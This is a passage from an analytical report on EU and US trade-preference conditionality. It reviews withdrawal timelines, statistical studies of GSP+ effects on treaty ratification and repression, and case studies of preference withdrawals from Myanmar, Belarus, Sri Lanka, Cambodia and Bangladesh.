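| Broken GSP+ undertakings, 2012 rules | 6 months for the country's reply, 3 to decide, 6 before the decision applies | up to 15 months |
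| Broken GSP+ undertakings, from 2027 | 3 months for the reply, 3 to decide, 6 before it applies | up to 12 months |
| Serious and systematic violations, both regulations | 6 months of monitoring, 6 to decide, 6 before it applies | up to 18 months |
| Exceptionally grave violations, from 2027 | 2 months of monitoring, 5 to decide, 1 before it applies | up to about 8 months |
| Termination of US GSP or AGOA status | Notice to the country and Congress | at least 60 days |
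| Customs fraud, EU | No fixed monitoring period | can be almost immediate |

Cambodia's case took the full 18 months, from February 2019 to August 2020. The 2027 urgent procedure saves time partly by letting a withdrawal enter into force before the period for objections ends. Normally, Parliament and the Council first have two months to object, and either can extend this to four. In an urgent case, the Commission must repeal the withdrawal if either of them objects.

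Most of the scope for delay comes before any of these time limits start. The EU regulations set no limit on how long the Commission may talk to a government before it opens a case, and the preamble to the new regulation calls withdrawal a "last resort". The new regulation also adds a requirement that the Commission analyse the social and economic effects before it withdraws preferences. Under the new procedure for serious violations, the Commission can postpone a withdrawal in exceptional circumstances such as a natural disaster or health emergency.

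The six months between an EU decision to withdraw preferences and the date it takes effect give importers time to move their orders. They also give the country a last chance to reform, because the Commission can cancel the withdrawal if the reasons for it disappear. During those months the country knows that the EU is willing to act, but it can still avoid most of the damage.

The EU acts fastest when its own producers are at risk. From 2027, if rice imports from a large supplier exceed their ten-year average by 45 per cent within a calendar year, the Commission must suspend that country's rice preferences at once. Cambodia's trigger for 2027 is about 313,000 tonnes. Customs records show when imports pass that figure, so the Commission has nothing to negotiate, but it has no comparable figure for judging whether a country respects freedom of association.

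## What statistical studies find about ratification and practice

Trade conditions can affect which treaties a government ratifies and how it then treats people. Researchers can look up ratification dates, but to study conduct they have to rely on monitors' reports, surveys and complaints.

### Treaties ratified to get into GSP+

If governments ratify treaties to join GSP+, many ratifications should come shortly before entry. Máčaj (2022), in *Impact of European Union Tariff Preferences on International Human Rights Treaties*, looked for this pattern in 23 countries, eight current members and 15 former ones. He compared their entry dates with the years they ratified eight UN human-rights treaties. The EU currently requires seven of these treaties for GSP+, and it required the eighth, a convention against apartheid, until 2012.

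The 23 countries needed 180 ratifications in total, and they had made nearly all of them long before GSP+ could have been the reason. Máčaj links only 11 of the 180 (6 per cent) to the scheme.

| Country | Subject of the treaty | Ratified | Joined GSP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Economic, social and cultural rights | 2008 | 2014 |
| Pakistan | Civil and political rights | 2010 | 2014 |
| Pakistan | Torture | 2010 | 2014 |
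| Nicaragua | Torture | 2005 | 2005 |
| Bolivia | Genocide | 2005 | 2005 |
| Cabo Verde | Genocide | 2011 | 2012 |
| Georgia, Guatemala, Honduras, Moldova | Apartheid | 2005 | 2005 |
| Paraguay | Apartheid | 2005 | 2009 |

Mongolia is a doubtful case, because it ratified the torture convention in 2002, three years before it joined. If we leave it out, nine countries ratified something that GSP+ might explain and 14 did not. (Máčaj's text puts the second group at 15, but his own dates give 14.)

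Seven of the 11 ratifications were of the conventions on genocide or apartheid. Máčaj points out that neither treaty created a monitoring body, so ratifying them brought no regular review by outside experts. Pakistan is the clear exception, having ratified both of the main human-rights covenants and the torture convention. A 2016 report from Democracy Reporting International attributed this to the government's plans to join GSP+. As the largest exporter in GSP+, Pakistan also had the most to gain.

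Máčaj covers only seven of the 27 current conventions, and the effect may have been larger for conventions on labour, the environment or corruption. He has no comparison group of countries outside the scheme, so his data omit governments that stayed out because they found the treaties too burdensome. The effect may also be small because most eligible countries had already ratified almost everything on the list, rather than because the incentive is weak.

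A list with less popular treaties would be a better test. In 2022 a European Parliament committee wanted to add the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, and five of the eight current members were not parties to it. The 2027 list omits the Rome Statute but includes the disability convention and the Paris Agreement, which the European Commission reports all eight members have already joined.

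### Enforceable clauses and repression

Studies of how governments behave can cover more countries if they look at trade agreements in general. Agreements with "hard" human-rights standards let a partner withhold trade benefits from a violator, while those with "soft" standards only mention human rights. In 2005 the political scientist Hafner-Burton found that governments became less repressive under hard standards but not under soft ones.

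Spilker and Böhmelt (2012), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, suspected that hard standards were not the cause of members' better records. A government that expects to go on torturing people has little reason to accept a clause that lets its partner punish it, especially if it can get the same trade benefits without one. Its partner would also rather not have to choose between losing trade and ignoring a breach. Hard standards would then appear mostly in agreements between governments that already intended to respect them, and members would have better records even if the clauses did nothing.

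They could not obtain Hafner-Burton's data, so they built their own from 249 agreements and 174 countries. They measured repression on a five-point scale that coders assign after reading annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. The scale runs from 1, where torture is rare or exceptional, to 5, where terror extends to the whole population. They first repeated her analysis and got a similar result. Then they took the 1,377 country-years (one country in one year) that had a hard standard and matched each with a similar country-year that had none, based on trade, democracy and ratification of two human-rights treaties.

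| Analysis | Country-years | Estimated effect of hard standards | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafner-Burton's method, 1977–2002 | 2,861 | −0.377 | 0.162 |
| Hafner-Burton's method, 1977–2009 | 3,788 | −0.442 | 0.146 |
| Spilker and Böhmelt's method, before matching | 4,117 | −0.318 | 0.193 |
| After matching, no other controls | 2,754 | −0.058 | 0.250 |
| After matching, three sets of controls | 2,754 | −0.123, −0.041 and 0.191 | 0.195 to 0.214 |

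Negative numbers mean less repression. For a government with an even chance of being at level 3 or worse, an effect of −0.377 would reduce that chance from 50 to about 41 per cent, while an effect of −0.058 would reduce it only to about 49 per cent. Spilker and Böhmelt conclude that hard standards do not reduce repression once we account for which countries accept them.

Their matched data give no support for an effect, but they can't rule out a moderate one. The estimate has a standard error of 0.250, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.43. Across that interval, the chance of being at level 3 or worse in the same example ranges from 37 to 61 per cent, which includes Hafner-Burton's result.

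The first and fourth rows differ in more than matching. Spilker and Böhmelt also dropped Hafner-Burton's corrections for repression persisting from year to year, and their method gave a weaker result even before matching.

Both studies also treat all hard standards alike. A country counts as covered if it belongs to any agreement with hard standards, whether the agreement affects a tenth of its exports or nearly all of them, and whether or not its partner has ever enforced the standards. If threats work only when the benefit is large and withdrawal is likely, the average effect across all these agreements could be close to zero even though some of the standards worked.

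The selection argument needs some adjustment for GSP+. Two governments negotiating a trade agreement can leave out a human-rights clause, but a country applying to GSP+ has to accept the EU's conditions as they are. Governments that expect trouble with the conditions may decline to apply and keep the smaller tariff cuts of standard GSP, though Pakistan's membership suggests that a large benefit can attract them anyway.

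### Reforms before signature

Countries that join might also have better records already because they reformed in advance. Kim (2012), in *Ex Ante Due Diligence*, studied US trade partners between 1982 and 2005 and found that they were significantly more likely to improve their labour protection before negotiating or signing a trade agreement with the United States. The pattern was especially clear before the US Trade Act of 2002, which signalled greater American attention to labour standards. Kim's explanation is that governments reform early to make themselves more attractive partners.

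If Kim is right, some of what Spilker and Böhmelt treat as selection is an effect of the conditions. If the prospect of joining a scheme raised a country's labour score from 40 to 60 in the two years before entry, and the score then stayed at 60, a study comparing scores just before and after entry would find no effect. Matching can cause a similar error. Spilker and Böhmelt matched countries partly on treaty ratification, so if a government ratified to get an agreement, they compared it with governments that had ratified for other reasons.

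Kim's evidence has its own selection problem, because the United States chooses its partners. A government that is opening its economy and reforming its labour law for domestic reasons may look like a good candidate for an agreement. Its reforms would then come before the signature, but the prospect of an agreement would not have caused them.

### Studies of GSP+ countries

Research on GSP+ itself is thinner, and its results conflict. In 2010 the EU commissioned a research centre at Sussex to evaluate the scheme in Georgia, Nicaragua and Peru. The evaluation found that none of the three had properly written the labour conventions into national law. It concluded that the available data were largely consistent with the view that GSP+ had not yet brought significant changes in practice. But the scheme was only five years old, and three countries are a small sample.

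The EU then reformed GSP+, offering larger benefits and monitoring countries more closely from January 2014. Marx and Lebzelter (2020), in *Is EU GSP+ Fostering Good Governance?*, tried to measure compliance directly by building an index for the ten countries that were then members: Armenia, Bolivia, Cabo Verde, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan, Mongolia, Pakistan, Paraguay, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. One version of the index covers as many of the 27 conventions as possible. The other uses a narrower selection that should measure compliance more accurately, but it has to leave out Cabo Verde and Kyrgyzstan. They find "arguments for an effective GSP+ conditionality", especially after the reform.

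In a master's thesis, *Is the European Union's GSP+ incentive scheme effective in promoting labor rights?*, Beiter (2017) reached the opposite conclusion, finding no sign that the reformed scheme had made members apply the labour conventions better. He paired eight GSP+ countries with eight outside the scheme, such as Pakistan with Nigeria and the Philippines with Kenya. Using International Labour Organization (ILO) reports from 2014 to 2016, he scored each country by how severely the ILO's supervisory bodies had condemned its labour practices. He adapted this measure from *The New GSP+ Beneficiaries* (Orbie and Tortell, 2009), which had checked the EU's use of the scheme against ILO findings. The three worst violators among the 16 countries were all in GSP+.

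The two results are compatible, because members could have improved after 2014 and still had worse records than the countries Beiter compared them with. He measured levels in the first three years after the reform, not the change from before it, so a country that began with a terrible record and improved would still count against the scheme. ILO criticism also depends partly on who complains, so a country where unions are free to report abuses can attract more criticism than one where nobody dares to.

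His comparison countries also faced trade conditions. The Commission now lists Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, all in his comparison group, as standard GSP beneficiaries, which can lose their preferences for serious and systematic violations. Borchert, Conconi and colleagues document such conditions across the EU's trade agreements and GSP programmes in *The Pursuit of Non-Trade Policy Objectives in EU Trade Policy*. Researchers will therefore find few comparison countries that the EU has not put under pressure.

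A rise in members' scores on Marx and Lebzelter's index after 2014 could come from the reform, but also from a change of government, economic growth or a worldwide trend. The average score across each year's members could also change without any country changing its conduct, because Pakistan and the Philippines joined in 2014.

More recent studies with stronger methods have looked at other questions. *Trading without special treatment* (Pradhan, 2025) uses the 2014 reform to estimate how losing EU preferences affected countries' exports. It compares changes over time in these countries with changes elsewhere, after allowing for earlier trade patterns. Many of the countries lost their preferences because they had become richer or had another trade deal with the EU, so researchers could use the same reform to test whether labour standards slip once the threat of losing preferences is gone.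 Mangini's 2024 study comes closer to such a test, but it concerns the American scheme.

### Why better statistics may not settle the matter

With so few GSP+ countries, even a well-designed study could easily miss a real effect. Suppose a researcher pairs eight members with eight similar outsiders and counts how often the member has the better record. If GSP+ had no effect, each pair would be like a coin toss, and members would have to win at least seven of the eight for the result to pass the usual 5 per cent test. If GSP+ did work, and gave the member a 70 per cent chance of winning each pair, the researcher would still see seven or eight wins only about a quarter of the time, and would otherwise find no significant effect.

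Ten years of data on one country contain much less information than one year of data on ten countries, because a government's record usually changes little from year to year. Countries also leave GSP+, which limits how long studies can follow them as members. By the end of 2022, 15 of the 23 countries in Máčaj's study were no longer in the scheme. Cabo Verde and Mongolia may soon become too rich to stay, and the Commission expects the Philippines to move to a free trade agreement.

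Scores on these indices change slowly. About 61 per cent of the country-years in Spilker and Böhmelt's full sample were at level 2 or 3 on the repression scale. At level 2, governments imprison a limited number of people for non-violent political activity, while at level 3 such imprisonment is extensive and brutality may be common. A government could release a few hundred prisoners or prosecute some police officers without moving between these levels. It could also double its number of labour inspectors without affecting its score, since the scale measures political violence and detention. Closer monitoring can even make a country look worse, because monitors find abuses that nobody had recorded.

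Aid also makes the effect of conditional trade preferences harder to measure. The European Commission reports that EU trade-related aid to the eight GSP+ countries came to €1.4 billion between 2021 and 2023. The EU and Finland also funded a €6 million ILO project to help seven countries apply the labour conventions, and four of those (Cabo Verde, Mongolia, Pakistan and the Philippines) are in GSP+. If labour inspection improved in those four, a study would have to separate the effect of the threat of losing preferences from the effect of the training and equipment donors paid for.

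### The Commission's 2026 findings and the dispute about them

The Commission's July 2026 report is useful because it covers both ratification and practice for the same eight countries over the same three years, though it has no comparison group and does not estimate an effect. All eight countries met the ratification requirements, and none entered new reservations.

The Commission finds progress on conduct mostly in laws, plans and institutions. Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan strengthened their laws against domestic violence. Bolivia, Mongolia, the Philippines and Uzbekistan reformed child protection. The Philippines drew up a roadmap on freedom of association and a strategy to reduce child labour. Uzbekistan continued its efforts to end forced labour. Mongolia added questions about forced labour to a national survey, which should make the problem easier to measure.

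The problems the Commission describes affect people's daily lives more directly. Many of the eight countries have reports of torture, little accountability for it, and laws that do not fully match the torture convention. Many also restrict the media and civil society. Child labour and forced labour persist, particularly in agriculture and the informal sector. Several countries limit freedom of association, and in many places few workers are covered by a collective agreement. The Commission also mentions causes that have little to do with political will, including economic crises in Bolivia and Sri Lanka and natural disasters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Sri Lanka.

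These findings do not prove that GSP+ has failed, since there might have been more torture or child labour without it. The Commission regards ratification as only the first step and expects monitoring and dialogue to improve practice over time. This view has some merit, because a government that ratifies a convention accepts its standards and reporting requirements, and the EU can then ask about specific shortcomings without appearing to impose its own rules.

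The treaty dates make this argument harder to accept. Máčaj reports that the Philippines ratified the torture convention in 1986, Sri Lanka in 1994 and Uzbekistan in 1995. Pakistan, the last of the eight, ratified it in 2010. If ratification is a first step, most of these countries took it more than 25 years ago, usually long before they joined GSP+. The scheme can hardly have done much to bring about the ratifications, so the case for it has to be based on what has happened since each country joined.

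After the previous round of reports, Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that some governments appeared to know that their trade benefits depended on their conduct, while others feared no consequences. It called for clear, public benchmarks and argued that the conditions had little credibility without them. Benchmarks would also let researchers check whether a government had taken a specific step by a set date.

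Pakistan's law against torture shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. The Commission counts the adoption of rules to implement the law as progress. 9DASHLINE's *Preferential tariffs but unmet promises* objected that Pakistan had created no body to investigate torture in custody, and that the 2022 law's penalties for complaints made in bad faith have discouraged victims from coming forward. Pakistan would therefore meet a benchmark that required a law but might fail one that required investigations. ISSI's *Pakistan’s GSP+ at a Crossroads*, an issue brief from an Islamabad think tank, similarly interprets the 2026 assessment as recognising continued legislative progress but finding that weak implementation had limited the results.

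The Commission says the 2026 findings will serve as a baseline when the current members reapply. It also says data are missing on torture investigations, child labour, gender-based violence and prosecutions for human trafficking, and it calls for closing the gaps in labour data "without delay". Unless governments start collecting those figures soon, the next review will be able to list new laws but will have little baseline data for measuring their effects.

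## What happened when preferences were withdrawn

The EU has withdrawn trade preferences from four countries over labour or human rights: Myanmar, Belarus, Sri Lanka and Cambodia. The United States has done so more often, and its best-known case is Bangladesh. In all five cases, the threat of withdrawal had failed before the higher duties took effect. The cases can still show whether losing the preferences changes a government's behaviour when the threat did not, and who bears the losses in the meantime.

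| Country | Benefit lost | Case began | Decision | Higher duties from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | All EU preferences | June 1995 | March 1997 | April 1997 | Restored in 2013, backdated to June 2012 |
| Belarus | All EU preferences | January 2003 | December 2006 | June 2007 | Never restored |
| Sri Lanka | GSP+, but not standard GSP | October 2008 | February 2010 | August 2010 | Restored in May 2017 |
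| Bangladesh | All US GSP preferences | 2007 | June 2013 | September 2013 | Still suspended when US GSP lapsed in 2020 |
| Cambodia | Part of EBA | February 2019 | February 2020 | August 2020 | Still in force in 2025 |

Trade unions began the Myanmar, Belarus and Bangladesh cases with a complaint or petition. For Sri Lanka and Cambodia, time in the table is counted from when the Commission formally opened the case.

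### Myanmar: sixteen years over forced labour

Myanmar's army made villagers carry its supplies and build roads and other works without pay. Pisani (1996) reported a union estimate that 800,000 people were working unpaid or against their will and producing about a tenth of the country's output. The military government told the EU that this was not forced labour, because two colonial-era laws allowed officials to call on the population for work. It also refused to let a fact-finding team in. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 552/97* (1997) withdrew all of Myanmar's trade preferences 21 months after two union federations had complained. The member states would restore the preferences only after a Commission report showed that the practices had ended.

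Europe's withdrawal of trade preferences from Myanmar affected less than 1 per cent of the country's exports, according to Collignon (1997) in *The Burmese Economy and the Withdrawal of European Trade Preferences*. Europe took less than 3 per cent of Myanmar's exports, and only 31 per cent of those were eligible for preferences. European companies also had little to lose. Poletti and Sicurelli (2022), in *The Political Economy of the EU Approach to the Rohingya Crisis*, found almost no business opposition to the withdrawal. Several firms, including Heineken and Philips, had already left Myanmar by the end of 1996 amid boycotts and public pressure at home.

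Most of the job losses that people associate with sanctions on Myanmar came from the US import ban of July 2003, not from the withdrawal of trade preferences. The United States had been buying more than half of Myanmar's garment exports. Frontier Myanmar's *Trade sanctions the EU needs to learn from 2003* reports the economist Toshihiro Kudo's estimate that about 150 garment factories closed and 70,000 to 80,000 people lost their jobs. In *The Impact of United States Sanctions on the Myanmar Garment Industry* (2005), Kudo found that small and medium-sized domestic firms and their workers were hurt disproportionately. Factories with foreign parent companies fared considerably better, according to the International Growth Centre (2023). The generals stayed in power, and the ban did not persuade them to end forced labour.

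In 2011, a partly civilian government took over in Myanmar under President Thein Sein, a former general. It repealed the two colonial laws, made forced labour a crime, began prosecuting soldiers, and agreed a plan with the ILO to end the practice by 2015. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)525* (2012) acknowledged that forced labour and complaints about it continued, but recommended restoring the preferences because the violations were no longer "serious and systematic". The EU had adopted that standard in 2008 in place of a stricter one the Council set in 1997. The European Parliament and Council then ended the withdrawal through *Regulation (EU) No 607/2013* (2013).

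The timing suggests that the withdrawal did little to cause these reforms. The government lived with it for fourteen years, then reformed quickly once the generals had decided to open up the political system. Over the same period Myanmar also faced an arms embargo, visa bans, asset freezes, the American import ban and an unprecedented ILO resolution asking members to review their dealings with the country. Poletti and Sicurelli leave open the possibility that this isolation as a whole contributed indirectly to the transition. Even if it did, the tariff measure was probably one of the weakest sources of pressure.

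Restoring the preferences had a much larger effect on trade than withdrawing them. EU imports from Myanmar rose from about €0.13 billion in 2012 to €2 billion in 2018, though the end of other sanctions and the opening of the economy also contributed. This growth gave European clothing retailers a reason to defend the preferences. After the army's mass violence against the Rohingya minority in 2017, the retailers lobbied against a second withdrawal, and the EU decided against one.

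### Belarus: a clear list of demands and a small stake

The Belarus case began in January 2003, when three international union confederations filed a complaint accusing President Lukashenka's government of blocking the registration of independent unions, harassing their leaders and putting one of his closest advisers in charge of the main union federation. The ILO investigated and in July 2004 issued twelve recommendations. The EU adopted these as its own conditions, so Belarus knew exactly what it had to do.

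The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Council Regulation (EC) No 1933/2006* (2007) shows how slowly the case moved after that. Belarus missed the ILO's deadline of June 2005. The Commission gave it six more months from August 2005, then examined three more submissions in 2006 and found no real commitment in any. The Council decided to withdraw preferences almost four years after the complaint, and duties rose only after the usual six months had passed.

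The threat had some effect. A union report, the *2007 Annual Survey of violations of trade union rights* (2007), found that violations in workplaces had fallen, probably because sanctions were imminent. But it also found no tangible progress overall and warned that a new union law could give the official federation a monopoly. In April 2007 the government agreed to negotiate over a Commission office in Minsk, which Brussels had requested in 2005. An EU diplomat quoted in EUobserver's *EU verzacht sancties tegen Wit-Rusland niet ondanks "charme-offensief"* (2007) had told Belarus not to expect GSP in exchange. A week before the duties rose, Belarus was asking for talks about the scheme itself, according to Agence Europe's *Belarus wants to talk as EU threatens to withdraw GSP trade preferences* (2007). It was evidently willing to make some concessions to keep its preferences, but not to allow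 independent unions.

Belarus is the only one of the EU cases here with a careful estimate of the trade effect. *The Trade Effect of GSP Removal* (Gnutzmann and Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan, 2017) combines three comparisons: Belarusian exports to the EU before and after the withdrawal, products that had been eligible for GSP and products that had not, and Belarusian products and the same products from Russia and Ukraine, which kept their preferences. Combining them removes the effect of anything that hit all Belarusian exports or all exporters of a given product.

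Exports of eligible products fell by 26 to 29 per cent relative to the level predicted by the comparison. For products that had sold at least €100,000 a year, the fall was 17 to 20 per cent, so the smallest trade flows shrank most. Even so, total exports to the EU rose from €4.4 billion in 2006 to €4.6 billion in 2008.

Most of Belarus's exports to the EU were outside the scheme. According to the EU's factsheet *EU-Belarus Relations*, more than 60 per cent of these exports in 2006 were oil products refined from Russian crude, which enter the EU duty-free from any country. Only about €500 million, or 12 to 13 per cent of exports to the EU, used GSP. The EU accounted for nearly a third of Belarus's trade, so the preferences covered roughly 4 per cent of its exports worldwide.

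Press estimates of the cost at the time were higher than the study implies. EUobserver put it at €340 million a year. That figure cannot be the extra duty, because it would amount to a tariff of almost 70 per cent on the goods concerned. Eligible products, including those whose exporters never claimed the preference, made up about a fifth of sales to the EU, or some €880 million. A fall of 17 to 20 per cent would therefore mean lost exports of around €150 million to €175 million a year. This is only a rough guide, because the study estimates an average across products without weighting them by value.

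The losses fell on makers of footwear, textiles, plastics and glass, especially small exporters. In a later version of their study, *The Impact of Trade Preferences Removal*, Gnutzmann and Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan point out that such losses can still create political pressure if the industries have influence with the government. But the EU had not chosen the products with that influence in mind. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Belarus (2007) complained that the measure mainly hurt ordinary citizens, and the trade data give this claim some support.

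Soon after the EU withdrew Belarus's trade preferences, Kryvoi (2008) predicted in *Why European Union Trade Sanctions Do Not Work* that the withdrawal would fail. He expected trade threats to work better on governments that violate labour standards to keep costs down than on those that do so to stay in power. Lukashenka's government feared that free unions could become the core of an opposition movement, as Solidarity had in Poland. It also had political backing from Russia, which accounted for almost 60 per cent of Belarus's trade.

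The prediction proved right, although the EU may have made failure more likely by making it unclear how Belarus could regain the preferences. The factsheet described the withdrawal as a response to labour violations, not a political sanction. But Schneider (2012), in *Human Rights Conditionality in the EU's Generalised System of Preferences*, notes that a 2008 regulation continued the withdrawal because of the "political situation" in Belarus. A government reading both texts could doubt whether labour reform would be enough. From 2014 the EU excluded upper-middle-income countries, including Belarus, from GSP, so even full compliance would no longer have restored the preferences.

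### Sri Lanka: a large stake and the same refusal

Myanmar and Belarus had so little trade at risk that their refusals are weak evidence of what happens when more is at stake. Sri Lanka had much more to lose. In 2008, about €1.2 billion of its exports, mostly clothing, entered the EU under GSP+. These made up more than a fifth of its total exports.

The EU alleged that Sri Lanka was failing to implement the conventions on civil and political rights, torture and the rights of the child. It opened an investigation in October 2008, during the last months of the civil war against the Tamil Tigers. The Sri Lankan government refused to let the investigators visit, so the Commission relied on a report by three independent experts. Schneider writes that their account of grave and officially sanctioned abuses left no doubt that withdrawal was justified. He also thinks their findings would have supported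 removing every preference. The EU withdrew only GSP+. This raised the duty on most clothing from zero to 9.6 per cent, still below the normal 12 per cent.

In June 2010, two months before the change took effect, the EU offered to extend GSP+ for six months if the government committed in writing to fifteen steps, including changes to emergency and anti-terrorism law. President Mahinda Rajapaksa's government rejected the offer as interference in the country's affairs. It had just won the war and an election, and several of the steps concerned powers that its security forces had used in that war.

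The economic damage was smaller than the size of the trade suggests. The extra duty on €1.2 billion of mostly clothing exports would have been about €100 million a year, yet Sri Lanka's worldwide textile and clothing exports grew from about $3.4 billion in 2010 to $4.9 billion in 2014. They might have grown faster with GSP+, and some factories that made cheap, basic garments may have closed even as the total rose. The effect of losing GSP+ is hard to isolate because the EU also relaxed its rules of origin for least developed countries in 2011, which made competitors such as Bangladesh more attractive to buyers.

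Sri Lanka's government let the state of emergency lapse in 2011 but kept similar powers under the Prevention of Terrorism Act. Broader reform came only after Rajapaksa unexpectedly lost the January 2015 presidential election to Maithripala Sirisena. Within a few months, parliament had limited the president's powers and revived independent commissions. In 2016 the country ratified the convention on enforced disappearances and applied to rejoin GSP+, and the EU readmitted it in May 2017.

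Voters had domestic reasons to remove Rajapaksa, including corruption and the concentration of power in his family. The main constitutional reform came more than a year before the GSP+ application. Later events also support the domestic explanation. After Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya won the presidency in 2019, parliament reversed much of the 2015 reform, even though Sri Lanka had regained GSP+ and could lose it again. The Prevention of Terrorism Act, which the Sirisena government had promised the EU it would replace, was still in force in 2025.

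The withdrawal may still have influenced what the new government did first, which is a smaller effect than forcing an unwilling government to change. The prospect of regaining GSP+ gave ministers an economic argument for reforms they already favoured, and the application gave the EU a chance to ask for specific commitments.

### Cambodia: concessions on labour but not on power

Cambodia's courts dissolved the main opposition party in November 2017, two months after police arrested its leader, Kem Sokha, for treason. The ruling party then won every seat in the 2018 election. The EU opened its case in February 2019, citing violations of political rights and of the freedoms of expression and association. It asked the government to restore the opposition's political rights and also raised union rights and disputes over land taken for sugar plantations.

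Cambodia's government made some concessions after the EU threatened to withdraw trade preferences. It amended its trade union law, dropped some charges against union leaders, released dozens of opposition activists on bail and relaxed Kem Sokha's house arrest. But it did not reinstate his party or end the treason case. The EU decided this was not enough and withdrew preferences for selected clothing and footwear, all travel goods, and sugar. These products accounted for about €1 billion a year, or a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU. According to UNCTAD, the EU took 28 per cent of Cambodian exports before the withdrawal, so the measure covered about 6 per cent of the country's exports worldwide.

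The EU withdrew only some of Cambodia's preferences, which spared most of the garment industry and left the EU with more to withdraw later. The partial withdrawal also showed Cambodia's government that it could refuse the central demand and keep preferences on four fifths of the trade. In 2023 a court sentenced the opposition leader Kem Sokha to 27 years of house arrest, and the authorities barred the largest remaining opposition party from that year's election.

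Nobody knows exactly how many jobs were lost because of the withdrawal. UNCTAD's figure of 150,000 affected workers includes temporary suspensions and may partly reflect the pandemic. The fall in the EU's share of exports doesn't measure lost sales either, because part of it reflects rapid growth in exports to the United States. The harm fell largely on garment, footwear and bag workers, most of them women, who had no say in how the courts treated the opposition.

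Cambodia's resistance is usually explained by China's support, which is partly right. China was a lender, an investor and a political ally, and its support made the government less dependent on Western approval. Poletti and Sicurelli note that the two countries began negotiating a free trade agreement in 2019 and reached a deal in October 2020. But China bought far fewer Cambodian clothes than Europe or the United States did, so it could not easily replace lost garment orders. American buyers did more than China to cushion the trade loss.

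### Bangladesh: a small penalty in the middle of a large crisis

Labour reforms followed soon after the US suspended Bangladesh's trade preferences, which can make the suspension look like a success. The AFL-CIO had filed a petition over the treatment of workers and unions in 2007, but officials kept the case under review for years. Then a fire at the Tazreen garment factory killed more than 110 people in November 2012, and on 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed, killing more than 1,100. President Obama announced the suspension on 27 June.

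The US withdrawal of Bangladesh's trade preferences affected almost no trade. The scheme excluded most clothing, which made up nearly all of Bangladesh's sales to America. In 2012 only about $35 million of the $4.9 billion in US imports from Bangladesh entered under the scheme. That was 0.7 per cent of the country's sales to the United States and about 0.1 per cent of its exports worldwide. The loss fell on producers of goods such as tobacco, ceramics and sports equipment, while exports from the garment factories that had prompted the decision faced the same duty as before.

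The United States then gave Bangladesh an action plan, which called for it to hire more inspectors, publish the results of factory inspections, register unions without obstruction, extend labour rights in export processing zones, and investigate the murder of the labour organiser Aminul Islam. Bangladesh amended its labour law in July 2013, recruited inspectors and registered many new garment unions. The United States judged the progress insufficient in 2015 and kept the suspension.

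At least two stronger pressures applied over the same months. In May 2013 European clothing brands and international unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a legally binding agreement that provided for independent inspections and required brands to stop buying from factories that refused repairs. It came to cover more than 1,600 factories. A factory owner who ignored an inspector could lose every large European customer, a far greater penalty than any in the US scheme.

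The EU had also warned, within a week of the collapse, that it was considering action under GSP. It was buying roughly 60 per cent of Bangladesh's clothing exports, all eligible for duty-free entry under EBA. It never opened a withdrawal case. In July 2013 it agreed the Sustainability Compact, a set of commitments, with Bangladesh and the ILO. The United States later joined the compact.

The order of events makes it hard to credit the American suspension with the main changes. The brands signed the Accord about six weeks before it, and Bangladesh's cabinet approved the draft labour amendments in the same month as the signing. Rana Plaza also prompted the suspension, after six years of inaction, so the reforms and the penalty share a cause. The suspension may still have had some effect as a public signal that the EU could go further. The accompanying action plan also covered union rights,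 which the Accord dealt with only in part.

The pattern of improvement fits this reading. Building safety, which the brands were inspecting, improved more than union rights, which the US had made a condition from the start. After a wage strike in late 2016, employers dismissed more than a thousand workers and police arrested union leaders.

### Comparing the five cases

The table compares the cases. The shares are approximate, and the column on costs is a judgement about what the rulers themselves stood to lose.

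| Country | Share of all exports affected | What compliance would have cost the rulers | Alternative partners | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Under 1% | The army's free labour and some control over border regions | China and other Asian buyers | Nothing substantial until the change of government in 2011 |
| Belarus | About 4% | Tolerating unions that might organise an opposition | Russia | Minor steps during the threat, no lasting reform |
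| Sri Lanka | Over 20% | Giving up wartime security powers | Buyers in the EU and US, who mostly stayed | Refused; reform followed the 2015 election |
| Cambodia | About 6% | Letting the main opposition party compete | China politically, the US as a market | Labour concessions, none on the opposition |
| Bangladesh | About 0.1% | Higher costs for factory owners and stronger unions | None that could replace the EU's clothing market | Substantial reform on safety, less on unions |

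Compliance matched what rulers would have had to give up more closely than it matched their country's dependence on the market. None of the four governments that the EU punished accepted a demand that threatened its hold on power. Cambodia's government made concessions on union law but none on the opposition party. Greater dependence on the market did not produce greater compliance. Sri Lanka had by far the largest share of exports at risk and refused the EU's terms outright, while Bangladesh lost almost nothing and changed a good deal.

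El Salvador's case supports the same conclusion. In 2008 the Commission opened an investigation because the country's supreme court had found parts of an ILO convention on union rights unconstitutional. El Salvador amended its constitution to extend the right to form unions to public employees, and Schneider reports that the EU closed the case without withdrawing preferences, even though a small inconsistency remained. The reform was already under way and did not threaten the government.

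The effect of having alternative partners is harder to assess, because every punished government had some. Russia's support gave Belarus a clear reason to hold out. But Sri Lanka's exporters largely kept selling to the same Western customers at a higher duty. Losing a preference margin of about 10 per cent hurts a factory but does not shut it out of the market, which suggests that a government may not need a new patron if its exporters can absorb the penalty.

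Either explanation could account for the refusals, because all four EU targets faced politically difficult demands and had some way to soften the loss. There is no case in which a supplier withdrew a large benefit from a government that could easily have complied, presumably because such governments settle first. The EU's choice of targets may also bias the record. Poletti and Sicurelli argue that it acted against Myanmar in 1997 and Cambodia in 2020 partly because European firms had limited interests there. If so, the EU tends to withdraw preferences where both sides have less trade at stake, and the results understate what withdrawing more valuable preferences could do.

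Five cases also provide no reliable evidence about deterrence. Kryvoi was pessimistic about Belarus and Myanmar, but thought punishing them might discourage other countries from similar violations.

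## Why suspensions are rare

Countries that broke the conditions and kept their preferences are better evidence about deterrence than the few that lost theirs, because there are many more of them and the European Commission has explained at some length why it did not suspend their preferences.

### How often the EU acts

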